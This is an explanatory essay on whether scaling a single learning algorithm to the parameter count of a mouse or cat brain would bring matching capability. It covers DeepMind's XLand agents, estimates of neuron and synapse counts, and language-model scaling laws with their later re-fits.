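# Scaling one learning algorithm to the size of a mouse or cat brain: does capability follow parameter count?

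## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

In machine learning, scaling means training a larger network by the same method and measuring what changes. Researchers usually measure a network's size by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most parameters set the strength of a connection between two simulated neurons. Their rough counterparts in a brain are synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal each other. The question is whether a training method that works in a small network would produce greater abilities in a network with as many parameters as a mouse or cat has synapses, and whether those abilities would come close to the animal's.

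The question was prompted by an announcement from the AI company DeepMind on 27 July 2021. DeepMind had trained a set of agents (programs that choose actions in an environment) that could play games they had never met in training. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) contrasts them with AlphaZero, the company's earlier program for chess, shogi and Go, which had to be trained from scratch for each game. The technical paper behind the announcement, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) by Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, describes how a single network learned to play so many games.

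### The XLand agents

The games take place in XLand, a simulated 3D environment. A program builds each world from ready-made tiles and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours over it. Up to three players move about in the world, each with a goal built from a few relations (being near something, being on it, seeing it, holding it, and the negations of these) joined by "and" and "or". A goal might be to either hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or stand near the yellow one while an empty-handed opponent is in view. An episode lasts 900 time steps, about two minutes of play, and the agent earns a point for every step at which its goal is true. The agent receives its goal, a first-person view and a few readings about its own body, but never its points, so at test time it has to tell from the view whether it has succeeded.

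A learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, together with the objective it pursues. DeepMind's was reinforcement learning, which is trial and error: the agent acts, at first more or less at random, and the algorithm shifts the parameters so that actions followed by more reward become likelier in similar situations. Plain reinforcement learning got nowhere in XLand, since an agent flailing at random hardly ever completes a difficult goal and so has nothing to learn from. Stooke and colleagues built several further layers around it:

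- A filter kept picking tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agent at its current level.
- Many agents trained side by side, and from time to time a copy of a better one replaced a worse one.
- Every so often the team started a new generation from scratch, had it imitate the best agent of the previous generation for a while, and then let it carry on by trial and error.

DeepMind trained five generations of agents. It reports that each agent in the last generation went through 200 billion steps across roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

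The agents' performance depended heavily on the extra layers. When Stooke and colleagues removed only the task filter, the agents' score near the bottom of their range of tasks fell by about 65 percent. With neither the filter nor a special reward for changing the world and then changing it back, the agent learned nothing useful early in training. So "the same algorithm" includes a system for producing suitable tasks as well as a rule for adjusting parameters, and a mouse-sized agent would presumably need such a system too.

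On test tasks that the team had kept out of training, the final agent earned some reward 95 percent of the time, and the remaining tasks were ones that a human could not do either, such as making an uncooperative opponent pick something up. This measure is generous, because a single rewarded step out of 900 is enough to count. A more demanding measure compares the agent's score on each task with what a fixed set of other trained agents could achieve, and on the median task the agent reached 112 percent of that level. On a separate set of tasks that the researchers designed by hand, it averaged 585 points out of a possible 900.

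Those hand-made tasks included versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which had appeared in training. In another task, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation the world generator could not produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. DeepMind acknowledges that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it recurs.

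On some hand-made tasks the agent never scored. In one, a chasm separates the agent from its target, and the only way across is to build a ramp. The agent fell in and stayed there; its training worlds had contained no pit without a way out. Other tasks require building several ramps in sequence to climb several floors, which the agent did not manage, though it had managed a single ramp. In another task, the agent has to lead a player who follows it to a particular floor. Because the agent cannot see the other player's goal, it would have to experiment a little to discover that it is being followed, and it never did.

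At least one of these failures was due to a lack of training rather than the size of the network. When Stooke and colleagues trained the same network for another 30 minutes on leading the follower, it learned to do the task reliably with no added parameters. Extra training might not solve the chasm task as easily, but anyone who credits a future success to size will have to rule out training as the explanation.

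### How small the agents were

The brain comparison came from outside DeepMind. Marius Hobbhahn estimated that the agent had about 3.5 million parameters. Anson Ho estimated the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, at 7.8 × 10²². He based this on 32 agents, each trained for 85 days on eight chips capable of 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and running at a tenth of capacity. The number of agents and the fraction of capacity are both guesses, so the total could be off by a factor of several. That total is for all 32 agents, and one agent's share would be about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

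Someone in the same online discussion pointed out that a fruit fly has more synapses than these agents have parameters. If fewer connections than a fly has were enough for hide and seek, what could a network with as many as a mammal do? By the usual conversions, a mouse-sized network has between 10¹¹ and 10¹² parameters, which is 29,000 to 290,000 times the XLand agent's count. A cat-sized network has about ten times as many as a mouse-sized one.

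### A bet that nobody settled

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about when advanced AI might arrive, had shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*. He compared the agents to GPT-1, the small first model in the series of language models that led to GPT-3. He thought two more papers and a few more tenfold increases in compute would produce the goal-directed equivalent of GPT-3.

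One commenter cautioned that the XLand agent is general only with respect to the layout of the world and the wording of the goal, since the physics never changes. The goals are also narrow. Joining them with "and" and "or" allows an enormous number of combinations, but a more expressive language would make the result more impressive. On some tasks, the agent seemed to try vaguely relevant things until one worked, which requires recognising success but not much planning.

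Kokotajlo was not persuaded by the point about physics, because humans and all their ancestors also evolved under one set of physical laws. On the goals, he offered to bet that the agents would do decently on goals in first-order logic (which adds words such as "all" and "some") if they were retrained with brains ten times bigger, for ten times as long, in an environment enlarged to allow such goals.

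The commenter replied that the work was novel only because the agent could handle unfamiliar tasks, so it matters which parts of those tasks were unfamiliar and which the agent had already met countless times in training. The physics was fixed, so it was familiar. People, by contrast, learn much of how their world works after they are born. A Bronze Age blacksmith, for example, knew things about metals that were not in his genes. The bet was tempting but hard to define, and hard to test unless DeepMind happened to run that experiment.

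The commenter seems to me to have the stronger argument about the word "general", even without any theory about brains, and a DeepMind researcher reached much the same view.

(That last sentence came out garbled. It should read: On the word "general" the commenter has the better of the argument, and a DeepMind researcher reached much the same view.)

Rohin Shah, writing in a personal capacity in the Alignment Newsletter, argued that a network can handle new values of a feature roughly when that feature varied a lot in training. Layouts and goals varied in XLand, so agents trained there can handle new ones. He predicted that the agents would fail on a goal such as moving all the pyramids near each other, because they had never encountered the word "all" in training, and in any environment that did not closely resemble XLand. He also thought that the same techniques might work in broader and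 more realistic settings.

The bet is also a weak test of size because it changes the number of parameters, the length of training and the environment all at once. If the larger agents had succeeded, nobody could have said which change was responsible. And a tenfold increase closes very little of the gap to a mouse brain.

### Three claims about size

People who expect more from a bigger network may have quite different things in mind. One is that a score will improve by an amount that can be worked out in advance. Such forecasts usually rest on a power law, a relation in which multiplying the size by a fixed factor always cuts the error by the same proportion. Suppose that every tenfold increase in parameters cuts the error by 20 percent:

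| Parameters | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.00 |
| 10 million | 4.00 |
| 100 million | 3.20 |
| 1 billion | 2.56 |

The error is proportional to N^(−0.097), where N is the number of parameters. The absolute gain shrinks at each step, and halving the error takes nearly 1,300 times as many parameters. On logarithmic axes the points lie on a straight line. We can extend this line to sizes that nobody has trained, but only experiments can show whether real networks stay on it.

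A bolder claim is that new kinds of ability will appear with size, so that a larger agent crosses the chasm that a smaller one always fell into. A power law for error is not enough to establish this. With the invented numbers above, growing from the XLand agent to the smallest mouse-sized network would reduce the error to a little over a third of its starting value, but we could know that figure exactly and still not know whether the larger agent would build a second ramp.

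The boldest claim is that the network will match an animal with a brain its size. This could be false even if the other two claims are true, because a network might improve as predicted and acquire surprising skills but still have very different abilities from a mouse. Comparing the XLand agent with a fruit fly already gives some reason for caution. The agent plays capture the flag, which no fly does, but a fly finds food and escapes predators in a world far messier than XLand.

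### Which algorithm?

All three claims depend on what "the same algorithm" means. It may mean reinforcement learning in games, as it did in 2021, or it may mean pretraining. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next item in a large body of recorded data, such as the next fragment of text for a language model. Pretraining corrects the network at every item, and its measure of error, the loss, allows direct comparison of networks of different sizes on the same text. A game-playing agent may go a long time without any reward, and its score depends on the task and the other players.

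Models trained by the two methods also differed greatly in size. *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* compares GPT-3's 175 billion parameters with the 139 million and 158 million of the agents that played StarCraft and Dota 2. It notes that most agents trained by reinforcement learning had fewer than 50 million, because making them larger had generally not improved them. By parameter count alone, GPT-3 was already the size of a mouse brain, but it had learned from text.

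A direct test of the 2021 question would keep the XLand method fixed and vary the model's size. *Proposal: Scaling laws for RL generalization* described such an experiment, which would use one training algorithm throughout and vary model size, compute, the amount of experience and the difficulty of the problems. DeepMind's later adaptive agent, with over 500 million parameters, was a partial test. Between language models and agents that learn from reward are agents that imitate recorded behaviour and networks that learn to predict their surroundings. *Scaling Laws for Pre-Training Agents and World Models* (2025) examined both and found power laws of the same type as in language models, though the coefficients depend heavily on how the data is divided into units. This suggests that the power laws come from predicting recorded data in general rather than text in particular. It leaves open whether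 an agent that has to find its own rewards would follow a similar curve.

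## How many parameters would match a mouse's or a cat's brain?

The usual estimate multiplies the number of neurons in the animal's brain by the number of synapses on a typical neuron, and counts each synapse as one parameter. For a mouse with 70 million neurons, this gives 140 billion parameters at 2,000 synapses per neuron and 490 billion at 7,000. Neuroscientists know the number of neurons fairly well and the number of synapses much less well. Counting each synapse as one parameter is an assumption that people make mainly because it is simple.

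### Counting neurons

Most modern counts of mammalian neurons come from a method called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, stain the DNA and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. They then add an antibody that binds to a protein found in the nuclei of nearly all neurons, which shows what fraction of the cells are neurons. Older methods extrapolated from small pieces of tissue, so a piece with unusually many or few neurons could skew the total. Spreading the nuclei evenly largely avoids this problem.

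*A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain* (Erö et al., 2018) reports that researchers have settled on about 70 million neurons for the whole mouse brain. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* uses a similar figure, 75 million. Researchers agree much less about individual brain regions. When Erö and colleagues compared published cell counts for the same region, two studies typically differed by a factor of 1.8, and in the worst case by a factor of 13.

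Many comparisons use only the cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, because it handles much of perception and learning. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* (Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos, 2013) reports an average of 5.05 million neurons per hemisphere in four mice, or about 10.1 million for both. An earlier count from the same research group gave 13.7 million, but it included the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and used a different strain of mouse.

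Popular lists give the cat 760 million neurons, often rounded up to 800 million, the figure the AI researcher Yann LeCun used when he compared language models with cats. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory count of 1.215 billion, about 50 percent more than the rounded figure. Of these, 250 million were in the cortex (including the hippocampus) and 943 million in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The researchers counted one hemisphere of one cat and doubled the result. Repeated samples of the same tissue usually agreed to within 10 percent, so the count is probably accurate for that cat, but it doesn't show how much cats vary.

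Brain weight does not reliably indicate how many neurons an animal has. In the same study, a raccoon had a brain about as heavy as the cat's and 2.1 billion neurons. A brown bear's cortex was nine times as heavy as the cat's but had nearly the same number of neurons.

*Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that a worker honeybee's brain has about 810,000 neurons, including about 430,000 in the optic lobes, which process vision. Insects have no cortex, and the closest equivalent in a bee is a pair of structures called the mushroom bodies, which together have about 170,000 neurons.

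### Multiplying by synapses

The table applies both multipliers to each of these counts. The popular cat figure is included because so many comparisons rest on it.

| Animal and part of brain | Neurons | Synapses at 2,000 per neuron | Synapses at 7,000 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee, mushroom bodies | 170,000 | 0.34 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Bee, whole brain | 810,000 | 1.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
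| Mouse, cortex without hippocampus | 10.1 million | 20 billion | 71 billion |
| Mouse, cortex with hippocampus | 13.7 million | 27 billion | 96 billion |
| Mouse, whole brain | 70 million | 140 billion | 490 billion |
| Cat, cortex with hippocampus | 250 million | 500 billion | 1.75 trillion |
| Cat, whole brain (popular figure) | 800 million | 1.6 trillion | 5.6 trillion |
| Cat, whole brain (laboratory count) | 1.215 billion | 2.4 trillion | 8.5 trillion |

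"The size of a cat's brain" can mean anything from 500 billion to 8.5 trillion parameters, depending on the part of the brain and the multiplier used. For a mouse, the range is 20 billion to 490 billion.

The multiplier of 7,000 synapses per neuron comes from estimates for the human cortex, and 2,000 is a better multiplier for the whole human brain. Common estimates for the whole brain are 86 billion neurons and 150 trillion synapses, or about 1,700 synapses per neuron.

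The average number of synapses per neuron is lower outside the cortex, where most of a mammal's neurons are, because many of them are tiny. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the cortex's share at 15 to 25 percent of all brain neurons. In the cat, 78 percent of brain neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are granule cells, which receive only about five synapses each. Its Purkinje cells receive tens of thousands each, but there are far fewer of them. If we multiply all 943 million cerebellar neurons by 7,000, we add 6.6 trillion synapses to the cat, most of which probably do not exist. If we leave out the cerebellum, the cat has 272 million neurons and between 0.5 and 1.9 trillion synapses.

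Measuring how many synapses a small volume of tissue contains and scaling up by volume provides a check on the multiplication for the mouse. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* multiplies a measured density of 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre by a cortical volume of 123.2 cubic millimetres to get 88.7 billion synapses. Divided among 10.1 million neurons, that is about 8,800 each, though the two studies draw the borders of the cortex slightly differently. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives 92,000 neurons and nearly a billion synapses per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, or almost 11,000 synapses per neuron. A multiplier of 7,000 is therefore reasonable for mouse cortex and may be low, while 2,000 is far too low.

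The number of synapses may be higher still. In *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020) counted synapses in the mouse hippocampus with an electron microscope that images the tissue in slices 20 nanometres thick. They compared this count with the number of fluorescent dots visible under a light microscope in the same area, then used the ratio to convert dot counts from 113 brain regions into synapse densities. Density was high in the cortex and hippocampus and low in the brainstem and cerebellum. For the part of the cortex that handles touch, they estimated at least 1.4 to 1.9 synapses per cubic micrometre, two to two and a half times the density above. At that density, the whole cortex would hold 170 to 230 billion synapses.

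I would not lean too heavily on that higher figure.

The ratio comes from the hippocampus and may not hold in the cortex. Direct electron-microscope counts in the same part of the cortex of young rats gave only 0.87 to 0.89. However, the method misses any synapse that lacks the two labelled proteins, so Santuy and colleagues present their densities as minimums. The number of synapses in a mouse's cortex remains uncertain by a factor of about two.

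The whole mouse brain has a volume of about 420 cubic millimetres, so it would hold 300 billion synapses if the density were 0.72 per cubic micrometre throughout. Most regions outside the cortex are less dense, so the true number should be lower. The figure of 490 billion therefore looks too high unless the higher cortical densities are right.

Existing synapse totals may also be unreliable. One widely copied list gives the mouse about a trillion synapses and the rat about 450 billion, although the rat has nearly three times as many neurons.

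*On human nanoscale synaptome* argues that the product of neurons and synapses per neuron should be halved, because two neurons share each synapse and it is therefore counted twice. This is correct if "synapses per neuron" includes both the synapses a neuron receives and those it makes on others. The mouse figures above need no halving because they come from dividing a total by the number of neurons, which counts each synapse once.

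### Bees as a unit

A tongue-in-cheek post on LessWrong proposed measuring models in "beepower", where one beepower is a billion parameters. The post estimates that a bee's mushroom bodies have 980 million synapses, based on 7,000 synapses per neuron and 140,000 neurons, a figure lowered from 170,000 because the counting method tends to overcount. On this scale, GPT-3 has 175 beepower, a mouse's cortex about 96 and a cat's cortex about 1,750.

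Beepower is a handy unit, but it covers only a small part of a bee's brain. Counting the whole brain with the same multiplier would give 5.7 billion parameters per bee. The multiplier also comes from humans, and insects seem to have far fewer synapses per neuron. The complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, or roughly 360 per neuron. If bees are similar, a whole bee brain has around 290 million synapses, less than a third of one beepower.

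### The rat that became a guppy

Comparing parameters with neurons is an easy mistake to make. Kokotajlo made it when he first estimated the size of the XLand agents. He assumed the hardware performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second while an agent took 50,000 steps a second, which gave 2 billion operations per step. He guessed that the number of parameters was somewhat more than a tenth of that, or a few hundred million, and suggested that the agents were about the size of a rat's brain.

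Parameters should be compared with synapses, not neurons. A rat has about 200 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each, or 400 billion synapses in total. Another commenter pointed this out and said the agents were closer to guppies than to rats.

Even a guppy is too large a comparison for the agent. A guppy has about 4.3 million neurons, which at 2,000 synapses each makes 8.6 billion synapses. Hobbhahn's estimate of 3.5 million parameters for the agent is up to 100 times lower than Kokotajlo's, and it corresponds to the synapses of 500 to 1,750 mammalian neurons. By that estimate, the agent is larger than the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,500 synapses, but the fruit fly, with 50 million synapses, is 14 times larger than the agent.

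### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

We can compare a synapse with a parameter by how much information each can store. Synapses vary in size, and larger ones tend to be stronger. Neuroscientists have estimated how finely the brain controls size by comparing pairs of synapses that join the same two neurons and so should have the same strength. In the rat hippocampus, they could distinguish about 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse (2^4.7 ≈ 26). Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, but they can often compress it to 8 or even 4 bits without losing much performance. By this measure, one parameter roughly matches one synapse.

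A synapse also stores information in which neurons it connects, not only in its strength. In most artificial networks, the designers fix the connections in advance and training adjusts only their strengths, whereas a brain also grows and removes connections. Picking one neuron out of 70 million takes about 26 bits. Real neurons mostly connect to others nearby, so the actual figure is lower, but it could still exceed the 4.7 bits for strength. A synapse might therefore be equivalent to several parameters.

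Neurons are also more complicated than the units of an artificial network, which add up their inputs and apply a simple function to the sum. In 2021 the neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict the output of one large cortical neuron, simulated in detail on a computer, from its inputs millisecond by millisecond. They needed five to eight layers. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

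The experiment suggests that a neuron does more computing per synapse than an artificial unit does per parameter, though how much of that computing the brain actually uses is unknown. It does not support counting each neuron as a whole deep network, which would make a mouse's brain enormously larger than the table indicates. Most of the imitating network's parameters describe how this type of neuron works, and the same description would serve for millions of similar neurons. Most of what differs between neurons, and most of what learning can change, is in the synapses.

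Another adjustment lowers the estimate, because much of an animal's brain runs its body and senses, which a language model does not have. In the mouse cortex, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that 62 percent of the neurons are in sensory areas and 10 percent are in motor areas. The remaining 28 percent amounts to 2.8 million neurons, with 6 to 20 billion synapses. In the bee, the optic lobes alone hold more than half of all neurons.

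Whether to subtract these areas depends on the comparison. Subtracting them makes some sense for a language model, although a language model also uses parameters to handle its input, and sensory areas learn and remember as well as pass signals along. It makes much less sense for the XLand agents, which have to see and move. A mouse-sized successor would need some of its parameters for those same jobs.

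None of these adjustments is precise enough to improve on the one-for-one rule. They suggest that the rule could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which is about the difference between its estimates for a mouse and a cat.

### Where today's models fall

GPT-3, from 2020, has more parameters than a whole mouse brain has synapses if each neuron has 2,000 synapses, and about a third as many if each has 7,000.

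Newer models are harder to compare with brains because many of them have two parameter counts. In a design called a mixture of experts, developers divide much of the network into blocks, and a small component selects a few blocks for each fragment of text. The total count includes every block, while the active count includes only the parameters that the model uses for a given fragment. The French company Mistral reports that its 2026 model, Mistral Large 4, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or less than 5 percent, are active.

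| Model | Parameters | Compared with a whole mouse brain | Compared with a whole cat brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 36% to 125% | 2% to 7% |
| Mistral Large 4, total | 1.05 trillion | 214% to 750% | 12% to 43% |
| Mistral Large 4, active | 49 billion | 10% to 35% | 0.6% to 2% |

Mistral Large 4's total parameter count just reaches the cat-sized range of 10¹² to 10¹³ and is twice the number of synapses in a cat's cortex, as estimated with the lower multiplier. Its active parameter count is below mouse size.

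The total parameter count seems fairer for comparing sizes, because a synapse count includes every synapse in the brain, active or not, even though only a small share of neurons fire strongly at any moment. The active parameter count is more useful for comparing how much computation a model does at each step.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was rumoured in 2023 to have about 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has not published a figure. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a database of models that includes estimates for undisclosed sizes, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains how Epoch grades them. Nine times out of ten, an estimate that Epoch calls "confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the true number. A "likely" estimate, which may rest on a detailed leak, should be within a factor of 10, and a "speculative"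 one within a factor of 31. If a speculative estimate is a trillion parameters, the true number could be anywhere from 32 billion to 31 trillion. The low end is less than a quarter of the smallest estimate for a whole mouse brain, and the high end is more than three times the largest estimate for a cat's.

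## Do language models improve predictably as they grow?

Language models improve predictably as measured by their loss, the prediction error that pretraining reduces. The loss falls along a smooth curve as a model and its training text grow, and one team forecast the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2 percent before training it. Forecasts are less certain for a cat-sized network, which lies much further along the curve. At that size, two curves fitted to largely the same experiments differ by about as much as the loss should fall between a mouse-sized network and a cat-sized one.

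A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 10 percent would have a loss of 2.30, and at 20 percent the loss would be 1.61.

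### The first curves

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They also varied the depth and width of the networks, which made very little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a similarly sized one with 48 narrow layers.

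The number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D, mattered a great deal. When only one of them was in short supply, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Increasing the parameters tenfold cut the loss by 16 percent, and increasing the data tenfold cut it by 20 percent. The trend in parameters held over six orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening at the largest sizes, though the team noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

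A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large network on a little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks learn more from each token, and they advised spending most of any extra compute on size. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the network about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. In line with this advice, GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

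### A different split

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways.

In the first method, they trained networks of each size for four different lengths of time and found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many sizes within each. A larger network trains on less text for the same budget, so as size increases, the loss falls to a minimum and then rises. The size at that minimum is the best for the budget. In the third, they fitted a single formula to all the runs. All three methods suggested that size and data should grow about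 equally, so with ten times the compute, each should be roughly three times as large.

The team then tested the conclusion on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, and it scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60 percent. Assuming 2,000 synapses per neuron, Gopher has twice as many parameters as a mouse's brain has synapses, and Chinchilla has half as many.

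### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually shrink it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so their shorter runs ended before the learning rate shrank.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan result and then changed the method one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. The table shows the exponent in the rule that links the best model size to compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and data grow equally.

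| Method | Exponent | Growth in best size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Also shrinking the learning rate by the end of each run | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Tuning the settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

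(Kaplan and colleagues got 0.88 at first and 0.73 after a correction for batch size, the amount of text the network processes between adjustments. The lower figure is the source of their advice.)

The suspected cause turned out to be minor. The last layer, which turns the network's output into probabilities, accounts for a large share of a small network's computation and very little of a large one's, so leaving it out made small networks appear to need less computation than they did. Kaplan's warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the optimal training run for some of the small networks. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) likewise attributes the discrepancy to the use of small models and to a parameter count that left out the embeddings, the parameters that store a list of numbers for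 each token.

These errors hardly affected large networks but distorted the results for small ones, which changed the slope of the whole line and led to the wrong recommendations for networks hundreds of times larger. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws appear even at a few million parameters, about the size of the XLand agent, provided that researchers tune each run rigorously, but it advises care in extrapolating from them.

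### The formula and its re-fit

The formula from Hoffmann's third method is now the standard way to write the law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited training text. Language is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes give the next token a low probability. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the scale of these extra losses, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

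The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and found that the printed formula did not fit them. Part of the error came from rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The larger problem was that the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them, so it stopped before it found the best values. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed this.

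The early stop also explains why the reported uncertainty was so small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, a precision that would have taken some 600,000 training runs. With the re-fitted constants, the formula becomes:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The re-fit also resolved a contradiction. The old constants called for about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The new constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the main result under a series of perturbations and confirmed it.

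Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller network on far more text per parameter because it is cheaper to run afterwards (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

### A bee, a mouse and a cat

The table applies the re-fitted formula to three networks, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The mouse and cat sizes are the lower whole-brain estimates, which assume 2,000 synapses per neuron and, for the cat, the commonly cited neuron count. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is 6 × N × D for N parameters and D tokens. The last row converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the network assigns to the right token.

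| | Bee-sized | Mouse-sized | Cat-sized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 140 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 2.8 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.357 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.356 | 0.058 | 0.024 |
| Loss, including the floor of 1.817 | 2.53 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Probability for the right token | 8.0% | 14.4% | 15.4% |

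Going from bee to mouse lowers the loss by 0.59, and going from mouse to cat lowers it by another 0.07. This is partly because the first jump in size is much bigger, but the gains from equal jumps shrink too. Starting from a billion parameters, repeatedly increasing both size and data tenfold lowers the loss by 0.40, then 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03. Each step therefore takes a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

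Training the mouse-sized language model would take about 30 times the compute that Ho estimated for all the XLand agents together, and training the cat-sized one about 3,900 times. Larger estimates of the cat's brain would require much more compute. At 8.5 trillion parameters, the top of the range, a cat-sized network would need 170 trillion tokens and 8.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

GPT-3 shows how much the amount of training data can matter. It is 25 percent larger than the mouse-sized network in the table, yet the formula predicts a higher loss, 2.01, because GPT-3 trained on about a ninth as much text. Limited data adds 0.13 to its predicted loss, and limited size adds only 0.06. GPT-3 was undertrained, so it is a poor test of what mouse-sized networks can do.

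### How far out has anyone checked?

The largest models in Hoffmann's fit had about 16 billion parameters. A bee-sized network falls within that range, while a mouse-sized one is nine times larger than anything in it and a cat-sized one a hundred times larger. One way to see what the distance does is to compare the original constants, unrounded, with the re-fitted ones:

| | Bee-sized | Mouse-sized | Cat-sized |
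|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants | 2.53 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| Re-fitted constants | 2.53 | 1.94 | 1.87 |

The two versions give matching forecasts for the bee but differ by 0.09 for the cat, which is more than the 0.07 gap between mouse and cat in the re-fit. The true uncertainty is probably smaller than 0.09 because the original constants are known to be faulty, but some uncertainty is unavoidable. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that a small error in the exponent makes the forecast less certain the further it extends beyond the test runs, and that having to estimate the floor adds more uncertainty.

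The most convincing checks are forecasts that a team publishes before training, because with enough formulas to choose from, someone can always find one that fits results already known. Marin, a group that develops language models in the open, made such a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the web page for a smaller model in the same series, the forecast came within 0.2 percent of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than the full run.

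A later Marin model was mouse-sized, at least by its total of 129 billion parameters, though only 16 billion were active. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the final loss was lower than the preregistered forecast of 2.252, so the forecast was, strictly speaking, wrong. The source is a social-media post, which carries less weight than a full write-up would.

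Developers also rely on such curves at larger budgets. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that one common shortcut, fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and taking its lowest point as the best network size, gives the wrong size even when the data contain no noise. Applied to the published data for Meta's Llama 3, whose training budget was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the method gives a network that is somewhat too small, an error equivalent to 6.5 percent of the budget, or about $1.4 million. That is a modest error at a budget 16 times that of the mouse-sized network, though the cat-sized network's budget is eight times larger still.

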